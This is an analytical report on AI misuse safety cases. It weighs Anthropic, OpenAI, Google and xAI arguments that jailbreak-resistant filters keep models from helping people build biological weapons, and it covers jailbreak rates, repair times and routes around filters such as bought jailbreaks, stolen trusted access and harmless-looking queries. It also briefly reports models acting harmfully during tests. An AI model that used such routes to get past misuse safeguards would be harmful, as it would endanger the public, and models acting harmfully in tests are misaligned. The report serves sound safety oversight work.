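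The method is also harder to apply to fast threats. Clymer and colleagues say this kind of case is hard to justify when someone could do serious harm with a few requests, or before the developer has time to respond, and they leave fast threats as an open question. The method is therefore better suited to biological weapons, which take a novice weeks or months of work, than to cyberattacks that an AI agent could carry out in hours.

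### Disasters too rare to count

Large biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check this model's predictions against records of them, as engineers can with the predicted failure rate of a common component. If a year passes without such an attack, the developer's estimate could still have been far too high or far too low.

The developer can check some parts of the risk estimate by experiment. A new uplift trial can test how much an unguarded model is estimated to help an attacker, and further red-teaming can test the estimated time to find a jailbreak. No comparable experiment can test the estimated number of attempts or the damage from a successful one. This is less of a problem for common kinds of cybercrime, such as ransomware, where researchers could compare a predicted rise in losses with what victims report.

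Clymer and colleagues advise treating the result with more caution the more it depends on the details of the model. A developer could measure this dependence by varying the uncertain inputs. If the estimated risk stays below the limit for every plausible value, it matters less that nobody can check the inputs. If small adjustments change the answer, the calculation gives little support to a decision to release.

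### The safety engineers' criticism

Engineers have used safety cases since 1965, starting in Britain's nuclear industry. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare that tradition with the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed, and find that the researchers have adopted the name but not much of the method. They mainly criticize what they call alignment safety cases, many of which concern models that might deceive their developers or escape control. They quote an earlier, more general paper by Clymer and others rather than the 2025 misuse case, so not all of their criticism applies to the misuse case.

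They object most strongly to arguments that a finished system is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and testing is only one of many steps. Without those earlier decisions, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision somebody has already made.

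The misuse case is partly open to this objection. It starts with an assistant that already has dangerous abilities and discusses removing hazardous material from training data only as background. In the safety engineers' approach, the developer would first try to eliminate the hazard, then reduce what it couldn't eliminate, and record who accepted the risk that remained. The misuse case does better after release, because it requires continued testing and a response when the risk rises. Clymer and colleagues call a safety case "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification".

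Feakins and colleagues also criticise another AI safety case for placing evidence directly under a claim without an argument to connect them. Several claims in the misuse case have the same gap, since the only evidence listed for them is "expert assessment". A reviewer would need to know which experts the developer asked, what they based their judgement on and how much they disagreed.

British safety regulation also requires more than keeping risk below a limit. Under its principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", a company has to keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. A developer that follows the misuse case has met its target once the estimate is below the limit, even if a cheap improvement to the filter would lower the risk further. Clymer and colleagues expect that developers would make such improvements anyway,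 but the argument doesn't depend on it.

Safety engineers also study how organisations fail, and Feakins and colleagues think this matters more as systems become more capable. The misuse case contains little about such failures. Its evidence that the safeguards will stay in place is that the developer has committed to keeping them and that an outsider is unlikely to remove them. Neither would have ruled out the mistake by Anthropic that left its biology filters off for its contractors for eleven months.

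## The arguments developers have published

A developer can argue that a model is safe to release because it lacks dangerous abilities, or because safeguards keep people from misusing the ones it has. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all begun making the safeguards argument within about three months. Each company said that its strongest model might substantially help extremists make biological weapons, and that filters and good security would prevent this, an argument that fails if the filters are weak.

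Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contains one of the fullest arguments of this kind. The company argued in words that the risk was "very low but not negligible", whereas the developer in the hypothetical safety case would calculate the risk.

### Anthropic's argument about known weapons

Anthropic was trying to meet a standard from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. The standard applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Their developers should make "a strong argument" that using or stealing the model won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

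Anthropic believed it had made that argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Making a biological weapon takes months, and a non-expert would need help with dozens of queries over weeks or months.
2. A jailbreak would therefore be most useful to such a person if it worked across the whole subject and kept the answers accurate and detailed.
3. The likeliest way to get such a jailbreak is to find one that is already public, as people easily can for most models without filters.
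4. Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak for its filtered models since May 2025, and it had fixed all but the most recent of those found privately.
5. Highly effective public jailbreaks are therefore rare, and the other ways of getting sustained help are less likely.

Anthropic applied its rating to both marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk is the risk its models add to that posed by other developers' models. Absolute risk is the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The claim about absolute risk is harder to defend, because a company's marginal risk can be low just because its rivals are careless.

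The argument covers only models with filters. Anthropic ran some weaker models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, without filters because it thought they would add little risk even if misused. In its trial of weapons planning, people with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.7 times the score of people with only the internet. The ratio for Claude Opus 4 was 2.53. Anthropic had set 2.8 as the threshold for stronger protection. Opus 4 was also below that threshold, but the company gave it the stronger protection because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need.

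Anthropic had not repeated the trial with Opus 4.6, its strongest model in February, so the report's best direct measurement of uplift was for a model released nine months earlier.

### Months of help or a single conversation

Anthropic acknowledged that a novice might get a detailed plan in one session and then carry it out alone, but said it was "not in a position to have a confident view" on this. It expected its filters to reduce this risk too, because they are also meant to block brief requests, but it was less sure by how much.

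Mowshowitz, reviewing the August report, thought a single conversation could help substantially. An attacker may be stuck on only one or a few steps, and one good answer could get them past those. This seems most likely for someone who already has most of the necessary skills. A complete beginner would probably get stuck repeatedly, and in the 2025 laboratory trial, eight weeks with unfiltered models didn't measurably help beginners finish the core tasks. The premise is therefore reasonable for the novices Anthropic had in mind, but much weaker for a trained biologist.

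Anthropic treated better-resourced groups separately, assuming that they could already make known weapons and that a model would therefore add little. Mowshowitz objected that making a task much easier matters even for people who could have done it anyway.

Evidence from later in the year makes it harder to justify setting skilled users aside. In its August post on biology filters, Anthropic cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The five biology cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) all involved researchers. Novices may be harder to notice, so these cases don't show that Anthropic focused on the wrong kind of attacker, but the February argument barely covers the kind of user Anthropic has actually reported.

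### One day in five to ten

In 2025, Anthropic forecast that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most 10 to 20% of days, or about 37 to 73 days a year.

A person could ask dozens of questions in one of those days, so the forecast is reassuring only if they can't ask everything at once. Someone whose experiment fails later might have to wait a week or more for another working jailbreak before asking for help. Anthropic also expected the available jailbreaks to make the model's answers somewhat worse. It thought it would very probably notice if jailbreaks became far more common than expected, and could then consider costlier remedies.

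The record up to February was better than the forecast, because Anthropic knew of no such jailbreak in about nine months. How much this shows depends on how quickly the company could fix one. If λ public jailbreaks appear in a year and each takes *D* days to fix, then, ignoring overlaps,

share of days with a working jailbreak ≈ λ*D*/365.

If two jailbreaks appear each year and each takes 18 days to fix, there is an unfixed jailbreak on about one day in ten. If each fix takes 60 days, that rises to about one day in three. If jailbreaks appear at random at a rate of two a year, the chance of seeing none in nine months is *e*^(−1.5), or about 22%. Nine months without a jailbreak therefore does not rule out a rate of two a year, and at that rate slow fixes would make the forecast wrong.

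So it matters that Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks found privately. It didn't publish the times, so nobody outside the company can calculate *D*. It might fix a public jailbreak faster, because its response depends partly on how widely known the jailbreak is and how much the fix would disrupt ordinary users. For a widely shared jailbreak, it could accept many more false alarms until it had a better filter.

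### Accurate answers and skilled attackers

In 2025, Anthropic defined the most worrying jailbreaks as those that get "detailed, accurate, and comprehensive information" on most questions in a field. In February it said that most jailbreaks it had seen seemed to make the model worse, sometimes substantially, but that it had done only limited testing.

That premise may not hold for more capable models. One of the two jailbreaks Cunningham and colleagues measured on Opus 4 left the model with about half its advantage over guessing, and later research by Zhu and colleagues suggests that more capable models lose less performance when jailbroken. If so, this part of the argument weakens as models improve, even if the filters stay equally good.

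Anthropic also argued that an attacker would struggle to discover a universal jailbreak alone, because extensive red-teaming had found only a limited number. But some testers are much better at finding them than others. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, government testers built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. Mowshowitz concluded from the August report that AISI, the British institute, is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, and he doubted that even AISI was close to the limit of what is possible.

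In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic reached this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. The company should now find more weaknesses before an attacker does. But if AISI also outperforms the bounties, this result doesn't show that Anthropic can match the most skilled attackers.

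### The other routes

Anthropic listed seven other ways to get sustained help and considered each less likely than using a public jailbreak. An attacker might discover a jailbreak privately or buy one, win approval as a trusted customer, steal a trusted customer's access, steal the model's weights, use a copy that somebody else had stolen, or ask only questions that look harmless. Anthropic redacted the remaining route completely.

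According to one published argument, an attacker is unlikely to buy a jailbreak. The seller would have to avoid buyers who might report it for a reward, and the attacker would have to be among the few buyers left. The purchase might also expose the attacker. This is a good argument about an open market, but it is less convincing for a private sale between two people who know each other.

Anthropic called misuse of an exemption "unlikely, though not implausible", and expected to grant more exemptions over time. In November 2025 it began approving individuals within large organisations instead of exempting everyone there. However, it offers Claude Gov, a version for classified US government networks, without requiring filters. It is willing to serve as many authorised users as it has capacity for, and it notes that millions of people hold the required security clearances. Those users have passed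 government vetting and can reach the model only from secure locations, so protection against misuse depends on the government's checks on its own staff.

Anthropic judged the seven routes one at a time and didn't publish a probability for any of them. Small risks can add up. If each route had a 2% chance of succeeding over some period, and the routes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 13%.

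### Why Anthropic revised the rating

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, the company explained that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic's biology filters had failed to run on those platforms for eleven months.

The argument failed because it assumed, without saying so, that the filters ran on all the traffic they were supposed to cover. Nothing Anthropic had written about jailbreaks had turned out to be false. A year earlier, the AI Lab Watch post had pointed to this weakness. It said some companies' safeguards seemed adequate when enabled, but it was unclear whether the companies applied them all the time.

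Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse on the platforms, but it now thought it more likely that there were other gaps it hadn't discovered.

Mowshowitz noted that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the February risk was twice or twenty times its original estimate. He considered "low" reasonable for biology at present. The August report also raised the rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but that change was due to incidents during cybersecurity tests.

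### Novel weapons and some numbers

In February, Anthropic rated the risk for novel biological weapons low, "but with substantial uncertainty", because Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough to help an already well-resourced team. This argument did not depend on filters. Anthropic had not extended its filters to all the relevant requests, partly because doing so could hold back beneficial research.

By August Anthropic's models were stronger, and The Next Web reports that the company now thought they might give such teams significant uplift. But Anthropic had also changed the threshold from AI that could "significantly help" these teams to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, and it judged that its models did not meet the new one. Anthropic (2026) lists three new versions of the policy between late April and early July. Mowshowitz called the new threshold a reasonable main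 scenario, but worried that it excluded other ways a model could help.

Anthropic did give numbers for this threat, which Mowshowitz summarises. It put the chance that a given group would try to make such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1–10%, and the chance that somebody would then use the weapon at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying the highest figures gives

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.002,

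or 1 in 500 for each group. The lowest figures give 1 in 200,000. Anthropic's overall estimates ran from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what these figures would produce with ten such groups.

The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, and Mowshowitz thought even the top was too low. He also pointed out that the chance of success should depend on how much the AI helps. A working filter would lower that chance by reducing the AI's help.

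### OpenAI's argument for GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model rated High until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model rated Critical, the same requirement applies during development. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards are needed.

OpenAI rates a model's capability in biology as High if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It gave GPT-5 this rating as a precaution, as it had with ChatGPT agent, without definitive evidence that GPT-5 met that definition.

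OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models, Astra and the cheaper Sol. OpenAI rated both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it had applied "our strongest safeguards yet". That compares the safeguards with OpenAI's earlier ones, but the test under the company's policy is whether they are strong enough for the model they protect. A company could truthfully make the same claim about every release even if its models' abilities were growing faster than its safeguards were improving.

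OpenAI had made the stronger claim for GPT-5.6 in July, saying that its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risks. Neither phrase comes with a number. Anthropic's forecast of one day in five to ten could turn out to be wrong, but it is hard to say what observation would show that OpenAI had not sufficiently minimised a risk.

OpenAI also reported that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and that it had adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz credited the company for reporting this plainly, but said the adjustment had only partly fixed the problem.

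OpenAI's approach has the advantage of covering cyberattacks in the same framework. Anthropic publishes test results for its cyber filters, but its risk reports don't list cyberattacks among the main threats. Mowshowitz found this odd. He understood the argument that a cyberattack might not be catastrophic enough by itself to be included, but thought Anthropic needed to address the risk in practice.

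### What SecureBio found

The best public evidence on GPT-6.2's biology safeguards comes from SecureBio, an outside tester. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the same underlying model with all its safeguards, with the biology filters off, and with neither the filters nor the trained biology refusals.

In one test, the model was asked to help get around the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With the full safeguards on, the filters blocked every request. With the filters off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

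Testing the finished product would have missed the problem because the filters were hiding it. Suppose the filters let through 5% of such requests when they were disguised. If the model refused only 2.1% of those that reached it, about 4.9% of all the disguised requests would get an answer, compared with none if it refused everything. The filters may also be off for trusted users, leaving the model's own refusals as the only protection of this kind.

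The perfect score after the fix is weaker evidence than the discovery of the fault. When OpenAI changed the model, it knew which behaviour SecureBio had tested, and SecureBio then repeated the test. The updated version might do worse on dangerous requests that the test doesn't cover.

SecureBio had only a little less than three weeks to test the model. It got access on 26 October, gave OpenAI its first findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before OpenAI released the model. SecureBio chose its own methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to get the most out of the model.

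### Google and the companies that showed less

Google published a much less detailed argument when it first relied on safeguards. In August 2025 it said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have dangerous abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The AI Lab Watch post found almost no information about safeguards in the model's safety report. Google didn't say whether it used filters to block harmful answers, or how well any filters resisted attack.

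Google has since published the research by Kramár and colleagues, including error rates for its probes. This fills part of the gap, but the research concerns requests for help with cyberattacks and doesn't address whether Google's filters would stop a novice from getting help with a biological weapon.

| | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
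| Threat | A novice who needs months of help with a known weapon | A novice causing severe biological harm; advanced cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Claim | Risk is very low (later revised to low) | Strongest safeguards yet | Safeguards are in place |
| Main evidence | No known public jailbreak; bounties and outside testing | Jailbreak tests; SecureBio's assessment | Almost none published about the filters |
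| Withheld | Parts of the evidence, one route and one safeguard | Details of biological test scenarios, as for GPT-6 Astra | How the filters work and how robust they are |

xAI said that it had "deployed filters" against chemical and biological weapons for Grok 4, without explaining what they were or how well they worked. The author of the post doubted its claims, partly because the model answered direct requests about making a nerve agent. That scepticism looks justified. A year later FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would cost $58.

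The post was more favourable to OpenAI and especially Anthropic. Its author thought both had published reasonable plans and decent evidence that their filters were fairly robust, but that neither had made a complete safety case. The author worried more about theft of model weights and about misaligned AI, because the industry largely knows how to prevent misuse through a company's own service.

The post also noted that in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the rival. Google said that following its own framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar rules. These conditions make sense if the aim is to limit marginal risk, because one company's filter prevents less once an unprotected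 alternative exists. But they also mean that a company's argument that its safeguards suffice may hold only while its competitors maintain comparable safeguards.

### What the companies leave out

Anthropic said in 2026 that it redacts text from its reports if publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or if the text is commercially sensitive and publishing it would not benefit the public enough.

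The developer cited public safety as its reason for removing text from the biology section of the February report. It removed the entire descriptions of one safeguard and one of the eight routes an attacker might take. It also removed parts of the text about the bounty, the exemptions, its search for jailbreaks on criminal markets, and how much jailbreaks damage the model's answers.

Anthropic has good reasons to withhold some of these details. A description of an unfixed jailbreak could help people use it, and an attacker who knew exactly where Anthropic looks for jailbreaks could trade them elsewhere. But the argument assumes, among other things, that jailbreaking a model makes its answers worse, and readers have to take that largely on trust.

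The February report also omits facts that would be less useful to an attacker, such as how many universal jailbreaks Anthropic had found and how many days it took to fix them. An attacker could use the repair times to guess how long a new jailbreak would last, but that is a small advantage compared with learning how to make one. Outsiders need these figures to test the forecast.

For the August report, Anthropic asked its own model, Mythos 5, to review the section on misaligned models for omissions and excessive redactions, and gave it access to internal documents. According to The Next Web, one criticism was that Anthropic had removed an important incident entirely when it could have published a less detailed version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but it left the incident out.

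Members of Congress have made a similar complaint about cybersecurity. Anthropic had told them that its production safeguards would have prevented three incidents in which its models acted harmfully during tests. Rep. Casar's office replied in a follow-up letter that this was "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" as long as the company withheld the logs.

### What outside reviewers saw

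An outsider can check confidential material without publishing it. Anthropic (2025) gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, all the redacted text from a report on the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage its work, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate.

METR (2026) later reviewed part of the February risk report and again received non-public material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence carried over from an earlier review, including five redacted passages, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to indicate where confidential evidence influenced its conclusions, so readers know which ones they can't check.

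That review concerned AI that automates research and didn't cover the section on biological weapons, so METR's access to other confidential text doesn't show whether the biology redactions were justified.

Government testers have come closer to reviewing the biology argument. Anthropic says the US and British institutes helped test its assumptions and identify where its threat models might need more evidence. In its account, Anthropic doesn't specify which assumptions the institutes questioned or whether they agreed with its conclusions.

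Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of a risk report. It had not requested one for the August report, and Mowshowitz thought it should at least request one for the next. Anthropic didn't know about the contractor gap when it wrote the February report, so a reviewer with access to internal systems might have a better chance of finding a missing filter than one who read only the finished argument.

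### What the law requires

California's frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they decide whether their measures are adequate. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

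Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Anthropic says its risk reports may meet some legal requirements but aren't designed to meet all of them, and that it addresses the California law in separate documents.

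The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models and lists chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks among the risks. A developer that signs the code must give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model that describes its safety measures and their limitations and explains why the developer judged the remaining risk acceptable. The public may get only a summary, with sensitive details removed.

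Neither the law nor the code sets a minimum catch rate for filters or a maximum time for fixing a jailbreak. But under the European code, a regulator receives a fuller account than the public does, so officials could question a premise that the developer had good reason to leave out of its published argument.
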